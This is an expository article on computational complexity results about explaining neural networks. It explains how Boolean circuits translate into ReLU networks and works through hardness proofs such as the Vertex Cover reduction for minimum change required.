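# Boolean circuits and neural networks: what complexity results say about explaining networks

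## What are Boolean circuits, neural networks and computational hardness?

A Boolean circuit is a diagram of logic gates that turns a string of bits into a single bit. A neural network is a chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and one that sorts its inputs into two classes also outputs a single bit. Any Boolean circuit can be quickly converted into a neural network that computes the same function, so many questions that are hard to answer about circuits are also hard to answer about neural networks. Since about 2019, computer scientists have used this link to prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can produce certain kinds of explanation for every network. Their proofs depend on exact definitions of the gates, the networks and, above all, the word "hard".

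### Boolean circuits

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007), the draft of a widely used textbook, defines a Boolean circuit as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead in a loop. The input nodes have no incoming arrows and hold the input bits. Every other node is a gate, which computes the AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it. The circuit's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to the output.

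A small function will serve as the example throughout. It comes from Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, who drew it both as a Boolean circuit and as a neural network:

Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3)

The Boolean circuit for Φ has three input nodes, an AND gate, a NOT gate, and an OR gate that combines the outputs of the other two gates, so its size is 6 and its depth is 2. We can evaluate a Boolean circuit of any size in a single pass from the inputs to the output, computing each gate once its input bits are known. On the input (1, 0, 1), the AND and NOT gates both give 0, so the OR gate gives 0. Evaluating the circuit on all eight inputs gives the truth table, in which Φ equals 1 on five rows.

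| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 AND x2 | NOT x3 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As the number of inputs grows, a Boolean circuit can stay far smaller than the truth table of the same function. The truth table of a function of n bits has 2ⁿ rows. For 100 bits that is about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A Boolean circuit on 100 inputs may have only a few hundred gates. Nearly all the hardness discussed below comes from this difference in size between a short description of a function and its truth table.

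Most functions have no short description, which Arora and Barak show by counting circuits. There are at most s³ˢ Boolean circuits of size s, far too few to cover the 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions on n bits unless s is very large. For n of 100 or more, almost every function needs a circuit of size at least 2ⁿ/(10n), so functions that can be computed with a few thousand gates are rare exceptions.

### Threshold gates and ReLU networks

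A threshold gate multiplies each of its input bits by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a threshold. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2 make an AND gate. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes an OR gate. A single input with weight −1 and a threshold of 0 makes a NOT gate.

A single threshold gate can also do more than any of these. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0, it computes the whole of Φ. When x3 is 0, the sum is at least 0, and when x3 is 1, the sum reaches 0 only if x1 and x2 are both 1. But a single threshold gate cannot compute some very simple functions, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The threshold would have to be above 0, because (0, 0) must give 0, and each weight would have to reach the threshold alone, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1. The two weights together would then also reach the threshold,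 so the gate would wrongly output 1 on (1, 1). Computing functions like XOR takes several threshold gates wired together, which form a threshold circuit.

Neural networks replace the bits inside with numbers. The definition that most of the hardness proofs use is that of Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. A network is a sequence of layers. Layer i takes the vector h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W⁽ⁱ⁾, adds a vector of biases b⁽ⁱ⁾, and applies a function f⁽ⁱ⁾ to every entry:

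h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f⁽ⁱ⁾(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), with h⁽⁰⁾ = x, the input.

In the hidden layers, those before the output, f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged. A hidden neuron can therefore output values such as 0.3 or 17, whereas a threshold gate can output only 0 or 1. At the output, f is a step function, equal to 1 if the sum is 0 or more and to 0 otherwise. Engineers usually train such classifiers with a smooth output function, but Barceló and colleagues point out that replacing it with a step changes no decision, because the trained classifier decides based on the sum that goes into the smooth function.

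By convention, the weights and biases of a ReLU network are fractions, so they can be written down exactly, and the network's size is the space needed to write them. The inputs are restricted to bits, although an image classifier, for example, takes pixel brightnesses as input. Barceló and colleagues accept this restriction because it keeps the theory clean and still covers several practical cases. A perceptron, which is a network with no hidden layers, is a single threshold gate whose bias is the threshold with its sign reversed.

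### Two meanings of "circuit"

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks use "circuit" to mean a part of the network, not a Boolean circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a neural network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In one of its examples, neurons that respond to curves take input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses the word for a subset of a network's neurons. These circuits are easy to confuse with logic circuits, especially because *Zoom In* also reported subgraphs that carry out AND, OR or XOR on visual features. But a part of a trained network computes with real numbers and need not behave like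 a logic gate.

From here on, "Boolean circuit" means the graph of logic gates. "Subnetwork" means a set of neurons and connections that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour, even if they call it something else.

An explanation query is a precisely stated question about a network, or about a network and one of its inputs, whose answer serves as an explanation. Some queries are functional, meaning that their answer depends only on the function the network computes. For example, "Does x3 = 0 guarantee the output 1?" has the same answer for every network that computes Φ. Other queries are structural, meaning that their answer also depends on how the network is wired. For example, two networks that compute Φ can differ in which neurons one can delete without changing the output.

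A recurring functional notion is the sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values fix the output whatever the other features are. On the input (1, 1, 0), Φ outputs 1. The value x3 = 0 is a sufficient reason for that output, and so are x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 taken together. The pair is minimal, because neither value fixes the output without the other. It is not the smallest sufficient reason, because x3 = 0 is sufficient by itself.

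### Problems, reductions and completeness

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about each member of a large family of instances. Satisfiability, for example, is the question "Does this Boolean circuit output 1 on at least one input?", and Φ is one instance of it. Restricting the theory to yes-or-no questions loses little. For instance, Barceló and colleagues wanted to know the smallest number of input bits one must flip to change a network's output, and they posed this as "are k flips enough?". An efficient method for finding the minimum would also answer that question, so if the yes-or-no version is hard, finding the minimum is hard too.

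An algorithm is called efficient if it runs in polynomial time. *Intractability II* (Wayne, 2018) defines this to mean that some polynomial in the length of the instance bounds the algorithm's number of steps on every instance. Evaluating a Boolean circuit on one input takes polynomial time, but trying all 2ⁿ inputs does not. Even an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, so a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists also rules out many that would be very slow in practice. The class P contains the decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

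Complexity theorists compare two problems using a reduction, which is a polynomial-time translation of one problem's instances into the other's that preserves the answer. Suppose that someone has an efficient test for whether two Boolean circuits ever disagree. She can run it on any circuit C and a circuit that always outputs 0. The two disagree on some input exactly when C outputs 1 on some input, so her test also solves satisfiability. If problem A reduces to problem B in this way, then B is at least as hard as A (Bun, 2023, *Reductions, NP-Completeness, Cook-Levin Theorem*). To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into it. Translating the new problem into the known hard one would not show this.

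A problem is hard for a class when every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class when it also belongs to the class.

### Five classes and five questions about Φ

Five classes besides P matter for explanations, and one question about Φ is enough to introduce each.

| Class | Question about Φ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there an input on which Φ outputs 1? | Yes, for example (0, 0, 0) |
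| coNP | Does Φ output 1 on every input with x3 = 0? | Yes |
| Σ₂ᵖ | On the input (1, 1, 0), is there one bit whose value guarantees the output 1 for all settings of the other two? | Yes, x3 |
| #P | On how many inputs does Φ output 1? | 5 |
| PP | Does Φ output 1 on more than half of its inputs? | Yes, on 5 of 8 |

All five questions are trivial with eight rows. The classes describe how hard the same questions are for an arbitrary Boolean circuit with many inputs.

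NP contains the decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. For satisfiability, the proof is an input that makes the circuit output 1. Checking it takes one evaluation, though finding it may take a long search. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which is why so many hardness proofs start from it. In coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. For example, one input with x3 = 0 and output 0 would refute the claim in the table, but in general there is no known short way to confirm that no such input exists.

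Σ₂ᵖ problems have the form "there is a choice such that for all cases something holds". After naming x3 in answer to the question in the table, one must still check that x3 = 0 works for every setting of x1 and x2, which is itself a coNP question. Barceló and colleagues describe the class as the problems that become solvable in NP with a subroutine that answers NP questions in a single step.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, whose answers are numbers. Where an NP question is whether a proof exists, the matching #P question is how many there are; Bun (2023), in *#P-Completeness, Permanent, Toda's Theorem*, lists counting the inputs on which a Boolean circuit outputs 1 among his examples. PP is the yes-or-no relative of #P: it keeps only whether the count passes one half.

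Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP or coNP is also in Σ₂ᵖ. Counting appears to be harder still. Seinosuke Toda showed in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ if each call to a counting subroutine took only one step. The same is true of problems that add any fixed number of further "there is" and "for all" clauses. Most researchers believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P and NP do. Hardness results are therefore conditional, and "no efficient algorithm exists" is short for "none exists unless P = NP" or for a similar statement about other classes.

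### What worst-case hardness asserts

If P ≠ NP, then for any NP-hard problem, every efficient algorithm fails on at least one instance, which may differ between algorithms. No instance is hard by itself. For any one query about one network, a very short program can print the right answer, because the answer can be written into the program. Complexity results therefore apply to families of networks and can't directly show that a particular network is hard to explain.

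Each algorithm must fail on infinitely many instances, since a programmer could patch a finite list of failures with a lookup table. But those instances can still be rare and unusual. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a function outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Deciding this exactly is PP-hard, but in practice one can usually estimate the share by sampling random inputs. A few hundred samples would be enough for Φ, whose share is 62.5 per cent. Sampling fails only when the true share can be arbitrarily close to one half, as with a function of 100 bits that outputs 1 on one more than half of its inputs. These borderline cases make the problem hard, but someone who wants an explanation seldom cares about them.

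A proof of worst-case hardness does not show which instances are hard in practice or how often they occur. Showing that most instances drawn from a stated distribution are hard, which is called average-case hardness, requires a separate proof. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work. Adolfi and colleagues defend it, arguing that so little is known about interpretability problems that it makes sense to find out which are solvable without extra assumptions. That seems right, since a researcher who knows that no method works for every network also knows that a good method must exploit something special about the networks it is used on. Adolfi and colleagues also say that experiments suggest the worst case captures a lower bound on real difficulty, but the support for this is thinner. The experiments they cite found that current methods return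 conflicting or unfaithful subnetworks, which could equally be a sign of hard problems or of poor methods.

### From nerve nets to explanation queries

Researchers connected neural networks to logic before complexity theory existed. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated neurons as logic gates. A neuron fires when enough excitatory synapses are active at once and no inhibitory one is, and otherwise stays silent. They proved that logical expressions can describe the behaviour of every net without loops, and that such nets can realise every expression of the kind they allowed. They also noted that many differently wired nets realise the same expression, and warned that they did not consider the formal equivalence "a factual explanation" of what happens in nervous tissue. Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians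 and scientists often call the paper a landmark in the history of cybernetics. Researchers began applying complexity theory to explanations of networks much later. In May 2019, Wäldchen and colleagues studied how hard it is to find the few inputs that determine a network's decision. A year later, Barceló and colleagues compared neural networks with decision trees and linear models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. Adolfi and colleagues extended the approach from a network's inputs to its subnetworks in 2025, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies how to discover subnetworks automatically with provable guarantees.

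## How does a circuit become a network, and when does hardness carry over?

Most reductions start from the best-known hard problems, which are about logic and graphs, not neural networks. Barceló and colleagues showed how to turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time (Lemma 13 of their paper), and they use this result in many of their hardness proofs for networks.

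### From gates to neurons

The construction first replaces every gate with one or more ReLU neurons. A NOT gate becomes a neuron with weight −1 and bias 1:

NOT x = relu(1 − x)

An AND gate with n inputs becomes a neuron whose weights are all 1 and whose bias is −(n − 1):

x1 AND … AND xn = relu(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1))

If all n bits are 1, they add up to n and the neuron outputs 1. If any bit is 0, the total is at most n − 1, so the neuron outputs 0.

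Barceló and colleagues build an OR gate using De Morgan's law, since at least one input is 1 exactly when not all of them are 0. They negate each input, AND the results, and negate the outcome, which takes n + 2 neurons for n inputs. The simpler relu(x1 + x2) would output 2 on (1, 1), and a later neuron designed for bits would then compute the wrong value.

Each of these neurons outputs a bit whenever its inputs are bits, so the network's values match the Boolean circuit's gate by gate, and no error builds up, however deep the circuit is. On inputs that aren't bits, the network need not behave like logic. For example, the NOT neuron turns 0.5 into 0.5.

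### From neurons to layers

A wire in a Boolean circuit can run from an input straight to a gate near the output, but a neuron in a layered network takes values only from the layer just before its own. In (x1 AND x2) OR x3, for instance, the first layer computes the AND, so it must also carry x3 forward for the OR in the second layer. Barceló and colleagues do this with an identity gate, relu(x), which leaves a bit unchanged, and they insert one for each layer a wire must cross.

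Their definition of a network also connects every neuron to every neuron in the previous layer, so they add a connection with weight 0 wherever the Boolean circuit has no wire.

The output neuron must be a step function, which is 1 when its input is 0 or more and 0 otherwise. The construction ends with step(2x − 1), where x is the final bit, so the output is step(−1) = 0 when x = 0 and step(1) = 1 when x = 1. Applying the step function directly to x would give 1 in both cases.

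The network's size is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. Suppose the Boolean circuit has s nodes, and so fewer than s² wires. Applying De Morgan's law adds at most one neuron per wire and two per gate, and at most triples the depth. Each wire then needs at most about 3s identity gates, so the network has at most a constant multiple of s³ neurons and a constant multiple of s⁶ weights. Every weight is −1, 0, 1 or 2, and no bias exceeds s in absolute value, so each number takes little space to write down.

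That bound is loose, but a reduction only needs a polynomial one. An exponential increase in size would invalidate the argument. For example, one could build a network from a function's truth table, with one hidden neuron for every row on which the function is 1. That network can be exponentially larger than a small Boolean circuit for the same function, so a method that is fast for a network of that size may still be far too slow for the circuit.

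### Several networks for Φ

The running example is Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3). Applied literally, the construction turns Φ into a network with six hidden neurons in four layers. The first layer computes the AND and the NOT, the second negates both results, the third takes the AND of the negations, and the fourth negates the result.

A person can do better by hand. For a bit a, the negation is just 1 − a, which needs no neuron of its own and can go into the weights and bias of the next one. This gives the network that Wäldchen and colleagues drew, with three hidden neurons in two layers:

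Φ(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − relu(1 − relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − relu(1 − x3))

On the input (1, 0, 1), both inner neurons give relu(0) = 0. The outer neuron gives relu(1) = 1, so the result is 0. On (1, 1, 0), both inner neurons give 1. The outer neuron computes relu(1 − 1 − 1) = relu(−1) = 0, so the result is 1. Both results agree with the truth table. When both sides of the OR are true, as in the second input, the sum is −1 and the ReLU raises it to 0.

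Threshold gates have a translation of their own, which Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, use to compare ReLU networks with threshold circuits. Let z be the weighted sum of a gate's input bits minus its threshold, so that the gate outputs 1 when z is 0 or more. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, then so is z, and the gate's output is

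relu(z + 1) − relu(z)

For z ≥ 0 this is (z + 1) − z = 1, and for z ≤ −1 both terms are 0. It would fail for z between −1 and 0, where z = −0.5, for example, gives 0.5. Krishnan and Mossel avoid this by using Muroga's classical result that any threshold gate on m bits, even one with arbitrary real weights, has an equivalent with whole-number weights that take only on the order of m log m bits to write.

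Replacing every gate of a threshold circuit this way gives a network of polynomial size and at most twice the depth. Barceló and colleagues avoid the doubling when they translate majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. They use the same pair of neurons but leave the subtraction to the next layer, which gives one neuron of the pair weight 1 and the other weight −1. The network then has exactly as many layers as the circuit has levels of gates.

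Φ is a single threshold gate with z = x1 + x2 − 2x3, so two hidden neurons are enough to compute it. With a step function at the output, it needs no hidden neurons.

| Network for Φ | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 13, followed to the letter | 4 | 6 |
| Negations folded into the next neuron | 2 | 3 |
| Threshold gate as a pair of ReLU neurons | 1 | 2 |
| Perceptron, step(x1 + x2 − 2x3) | 0 | 0 |

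### The transfer argument

If a query is hard for Boolean circuits, then under the same hardness assumption, no efficient method can answer it on every ReLU network. Such a method would also answer the query efficiently for circuits. Given a Boolean circuit C, an input x and perhaps a number k, one could build the network for C, run the method on it with the same x and k, and report the answer.

The argument needs five things to be true:

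- The translation takes polynomial time.
- The network computes the same function as the Boolean circuit.
- The query is functional, so that its answer depends only on that function.
- The other parts of the instance, such as x and k, carry over in a way that preserves the answer.
- The query is hard for Boolean circuits.

Lemma 13 shows that a circuit can be translated in polynomial time into a network that computes the same function, so a hardness proof doesn't have to prove this again for each query. For a functional query, the rest of the proof is usually short. For example, counting the inputs on which a Boolean formula is true is #P-complete, so Barceló and colleagues conclude directly that counting the inputs on which a network outputs 1 is #P-hard.

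Wäldchen and colleagues prove their hardness results for Boolean functions written as logical expressions, then extend one of them to neural networks in a single sentence that appeals to the connection between the two. Lemma 13 supplies the missing step. That result rules out approximation to within a factor that depends on the number of inputs, and it carries over to networks because the network has exactly the same inputs as the original function.

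One can tell whether a query is functional by checking whether its definition mentions anything about the model besides its outputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show that several common queries compare the classifier's output on an input x with its output after the values of some set of features are changed. A set of features is a sufficient reason if no change to the other features alters the output. Other queries require that some change to a given set does alter it, or concern how many changes do. Amir and colleagues write the general form in second-order logic, which can also express limits on the size of an explanation. All queries of this form are functional.

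Some of the queries involve two models, a classifier and a second network that checks whether an input is realistic enough to count. The transfer argument also works for these queries, but it requires translating two Boolean circuits, one for each model.

An ordinary reduction may change a number in the instance, such as k, as long as the answer stays the same. For example, if the translation adds an input bit that always has to be flipped, k flips for the original circuit become k + 1 for the network. A proof of NP-hardness still holds after this change. But some results are about whether a problem becomes easy when k is small, and for those a reduction must not turn a small k into a large one. Barceló and colleagues therefore require the new k to be bounded by a function of the old one, regardless of the circuit's size.

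### Why questions about neurons do not transfer

A structural query fails the requirement that the answer depend only on the function. For example, the answer differs between two of the networks for Φ when the query is "Can one delete a hidden neuron (set its value to 0) without changing the output on any input?"

In the network with three hidden neurons, removing any one of them changes the output on at least one input. Without relu(x1 + x2 − 1), the output on (1, 1, 1) changes from 1 to 0. Without relu(1 − x3), the output on (0, 0, 0) also changes from 1 to 0. Without the outer neuron, the network outputs 1 on every input.

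In the network with two hidden neurons, the answer is yes. With the usual step at the end, the network outputs step(2(relu(z + 1) − relu(z)) − 1). If we delete relu(z), the output is still 1 when z is 0 or more, because relu(z + 1) is at least 1, and still 0 when z is −1 or less, because relu(z + 1) is 0. The second neuron kept the value before the step at exactly 1 when z is 0 or more, but the step outputs 1 for any positive value.

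Both networks compute Φ, so the function alone does not determine the answer to the query. The construction in Lemma 13 also adds neurons that correspond to no gate, and the answer can depend on them, so a hardness proof about deleting gates from a Boolean circuit does not automatically carry over to the network. Adolfi and colleagues therefore had to construct reductions specifically for subnetworks.

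How small a network for a given function can be depends only on the function, so this question is functional by the definition, but the transfer argument still fails. The matching question for Boolean circuits is about the fewest gates, which is a different number from the fewest neurons. For example, Φ needs several AND, OR and NOT gates but no hidden neurons. The translation preserves the function, but it need not turn the smallest Boolean circuit into the smallest network.

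So the question about neurons needs its own proof, and *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives one. It encodes a satisfiability problem in a target function so that the number of hidden neurons a network needs depends on whether the problem has a solution. Finding the exact minimum is therefore NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even when they have only one input and one output.

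### What the translation does not prove

The translation shows that a query is at least as hard for networks as for Boolean circuits. The query could in principle be much harder for networks, because they handle fractions of any size and most of them did not come from a Boolean circuit. Proving that the network version is NP-complete therefore also requires a proof that it belongs to NP.

That proof is often easy. Suppose the query is whether some input close to x gets a different output. Such an input is a short proof of a "yes", and we can check it by evaluating the network on both inputs. This takes polynomial time because the weights are fractions and the lengths of the numbers grow roughly by addition from layer to layer.

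Some problems about networks may not be in NP. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Bertschinger and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer is complete for ∃ℝ. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers believe that it is larger than NP.

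Translating one kind of model into another can also show that a query belongs to a complexity class, but membership carries over from the second model to the first, the opposite direction from hardness. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) gives an example with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of ReLU networks can be rewritten as one ReLU network, so a certain kind of explanation query that is in NP for single networks is also in NP for ensembles. Carrying membership from circuits to networks would require translating networks into Boolean circuits, and Lemma 13 only translates circuits into networks.

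The direction of the translation matters most for easy cases. Satisfiability is easy for Boolean circuits that are an OR of ANDs, as Φ is, because it is enough to find one AND that does not require the same bit to be both 0 and 1. This result carries over only to networks that one can efficiently turn back into an OR of ANDs. An arbitrary network does not come with such a circuit, and for some functions every OR of ANDs is exponentially large. However, an efficient method for all ReLU networks would immediately give one for all Boolean circuits.

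Similarly, a proof that a query is hard for a restricted family of networks needs a translation that produces networks in that family. Lemma 13 generally produces networks with more than one hidden layer, so a hardness proof for networks with one hidden layer needs a construction that uses fewer layers.

### Minimum change required

Minimum change required, as Barceló and colleagues call it, is the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k bits of an input x can change a network's output.

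The answer is an explanation because it identifies what would have changed the outcome. In an example from the same paper, an automatic system rejects an article submitted to a journal, and the explanation is that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough to get it accepted.

Φ outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 0). It also outputs 1 on the three inputs that differ from this one in one bit, which are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). But it outputs 0 on (0, 1, 1), which differs in two bits. So the answer is no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2, whichever network for Φ we use.

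Barceló and colleagues prove the query NP-hard by reducing Vertex Cover, an NP-complete problem, to it. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge, and the problem is to decide whether a graph has one with at most k vertices. In a triangle, one vertex touches only two of the three edges, so the smallest vertex cover has two vertices.

To turn a graph into a network, the reduction gives each vertex u a bit xu, which is 1 if u is in the chosen set. For each edge between u and v it includes the clause xu OR xv, and it joins these clauses with AND. The formula is true exactly when the chosen set is a vertex cover. Lemma 13 turns the formula into a network. The input to explain is all zeros, so no vertices are chosen, and k stays the same.

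One can fold the gates together here too, and end up with a single hidden layer. Each edge between u and v gets one hidden neuron,

relu(1 − xu − xv)

which is 1 if neither end of the edge is chosen and 0 otherwise. The output is step(−sum), where the sum runs over all the hidden neurons. It is 1 only if every hidden neuron is 0, that is, only if no edge has been missed. For a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, the network works like this:

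| Input (x1, x2, x3) | relu(1 − x1 − x2) | relu(1 − x1 − x3) | relu(1 − x2 − x3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | step(−3) = 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | step(−1) = 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | step(−1) = 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | step(−1) = 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | step(0) = 1 |

At input (0, 0, 0), no single bit flip changes the output, but flipping the first two bits does. The minimum change is therefore 2 bits, the size of the smallest vertex cover.

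This works for every graph with at least one edge. On the all-zero input, every hidden neuron is 1, so the output is 0. If the graph has a vertex cover with at most k vertices, flipping their bits sets every hidden neuron to 0 and changes the output to 1. Conversely, if flipping at most k bits changes the output to 1, then every hidden neuron is 0. Every edge therefore has an endpoint whose bit was flipped, and these endpoints form a vertex cover with at most k vertices. A graph without edges has an empty vertex cover, so the answer for it is always "yes".

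The network has one input per vertex and one hidden neuron per edge, and all its weights are 0 or −1, so building it takes polynomial time. An efficient method for answering minimum change required on these networks would therefore solve Vertex Cover on every graph, which is impossible unless P = NP. Since the query is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

### Shallow networks are not exempt

Even shallow networks can be hard to explain. Minimum change required is easy for a perceptron, because it is enough to rank the bits by how far each flip moves the weighted sum towards the other side of the threshold and then flip the top k. But the triangle construction shows that one hidden layer is enough to make the query NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues observe that all their hardness results for networks already hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

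The trick of using one neuron for each violated condition also works for problems that don't involve graphs, such as 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether an AND of clauses can be made true, where each clause is an OR of three variables or negated variables. The clause x1 OR (NOT x2) OR x3 is false only on (0, 1, 0), and the neuron relu(x2 − x1 − x3) is 1 on that input and 0 on the other seven.

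*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) uses neurons of this kind to study a different problem, finding an input that makes a network produce a given output. Its translation keeps the number of inputs equal to the number n of variables, which allows a sharper conclusion than NP-hardness. If no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, as many researchers assume, then no algorithm for inverting a network is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, even for two-layer networks.

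*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* also reduces 3-SAT to a network with one hidden layer. The explanations in question are inputs close to the original one that bring the output near a desired value. Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 0 if the clause is true and a number M if it is false. A variable and its negation are separate inputs, so setting both to 1 for every variable would make every clause true. To rule this out, an extra neuron for each variable outputs M if the variable and its negation are both 1.

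An approximate answer can be easier to find than an exact one. For Vertex Cover, a simple efficient method finds a cover at most twice the smallest size by repeatedly picking an edge that nothing covers yet and adding both of its ends. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the problem of finding the smallest total change to a network's inputs that alters its decision, where the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. It uses a reduction from Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they contain every element. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks in general can guarantee a result within a factor slightly below ln n of the smallest change, where n is the number of hidden neurons. This rules out a fixed factor like the one for Vertex Cover, because ln n grows with the size of the network.

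Limiting k to small values is a more promising way to avoid the hardness, since an explanation that lists hundreds of changes is not much use. One algorithm solves Vertex Cover in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. For k = 10, that is about a thousand times the size of the graph, which is practical even for very large graphs. So although explaining the networks built from graphs above is hard in general, it is manageable when we want only a short explanation and know which graph the network came from.

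Even this probably fails for deeper networks. Barceló and colleagues measure the difficulty of problems with small k using a series of classes, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which they define through circuits of majority gates. Larger numbers in the brackets allow deeper circuits. When a network's weights have few digits and it has 3t + 3 layers, including the output, minimum change required is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. If all the classes in the series differ, as researchers in the area assume but have not proved, the query is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

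This gives some support to the common belief that shallow networks are easier to explain, although the gap between 6 and 36 layers is wide, and the theorem does not separate networks with 6 layers from networks with 12. But the query is already hard for W(Maj)[1] at 6 layers, so even for networks this shallow, asking for only a few changes probably does not make it easy in the worst case.

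## Can every network be turned back into a circuit?

If a ReLU network's inputs are bits, its weights are fractions and a threshold turns its output into a bit, an algorithm can always convert it into an equivalent Boolean circuit in polynomial time. But with some smooth activation functions, two neurons can compute functions that no small Boolean circuit can. And when the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, some questions that are hard for bit inputs become easy.

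### Threshold gates with awkward weights

If every neuron applies a step function and the inputs are bits, the network is already a threshold circuit. Each threshold gate can then be built from AND, OR and NOT gates. When the weights are whole numbers, each input bit determines whether its weight is counted, adders sum the counted weights, and a comparator checks the total against the threshold. Adders and comparators are small Boolean circuits, so the result has polynomial size. If the weights are fractions, multiplying them and the threshold by a common denominator gives whole numbers without changing the gate's output.

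A Boolean circuit can't hold weights with infinitely many digits, but we can always replace a threshold gate's weights with ones that have finitely many digits without changing its output. Take the weights √2, √3 and −π with a threshold of 0. When x3 = 0, the sum is at least 0. When x3 = 1, the sum is negative unless x1 and x2 are both 1, in which case it is √2 + √3 − π, or about 0.005. So the gate computes the running example Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), just as it would with the weights 1, 1 and −2.

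Muroga's result on whole-number weights covers every threshold gate in this way, and Krishnan and Mossel sketch its proof. A gate with m input bits has 2ᵐ possible inputs, and each gives a linear inequality that the weights and the threshold must satisfy. The inequalities define a region with flat sides, and any point in it gives a working gate. The corners of the region are solutions of small systems of linear equations with simple coefficients, so Cramer's rule expresses their coordinates as ratios of determinants no larger than about m to the power m/2. Multiplying by the common denominator gives whole numbers. For a gate with 1,000 inputs, each weight needs about 5,000 binary digits, which is large but still polynomial in the number of inputs. Maass (1997) notes in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* that Håstad later showed this bound to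 be the best possible in general.

Maass concludes that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size compute the same functions whether their weights are arbitrary real numbers, fractions, whole numbers or only −1, 0 and 1. Complexity theorists call this class of functions TC⁰.

### ReLU networks on bits

A hidden ReLU neuron outputs a number, so a Boolean circuit has to compute that number digit by digit. Multipliers and adders produce the weighted sum. The ReLU then replaces every digit with 0 if the sum is negative, which takes one AND gate per digit. If the weights are fractions, the numbers gain a polynomial number of digits at each layer, so the whole circuit has polynomial size, however deep the network is.

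On binary inputs, a functional query can't be much harder for networks than for circuits, a possibility that the translation from circuits to networks left open. Given a network, one can build its Boolean circuit and ask the same query about that circuit, so a query that is in NP or Σ₂ᵖ for circuits is in the same class for networks. This argument doesn't apply to structural queries, because each neuron becomes a block of gates, and deleting one gate is not equivalent to deleting a neuron.

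The argument uses the weights as written, so it doesn't cover networks with arbitrary real weights. Muroga's proof fails for these networks after the first layer. The proof can replace the weights of each threshold gate separately because the gate outputs a bit. But a ReLU neuron outputs a real number, which the next layer multiplies by another weight, so the inequalities contain products of unknown weights and are no longer linear.

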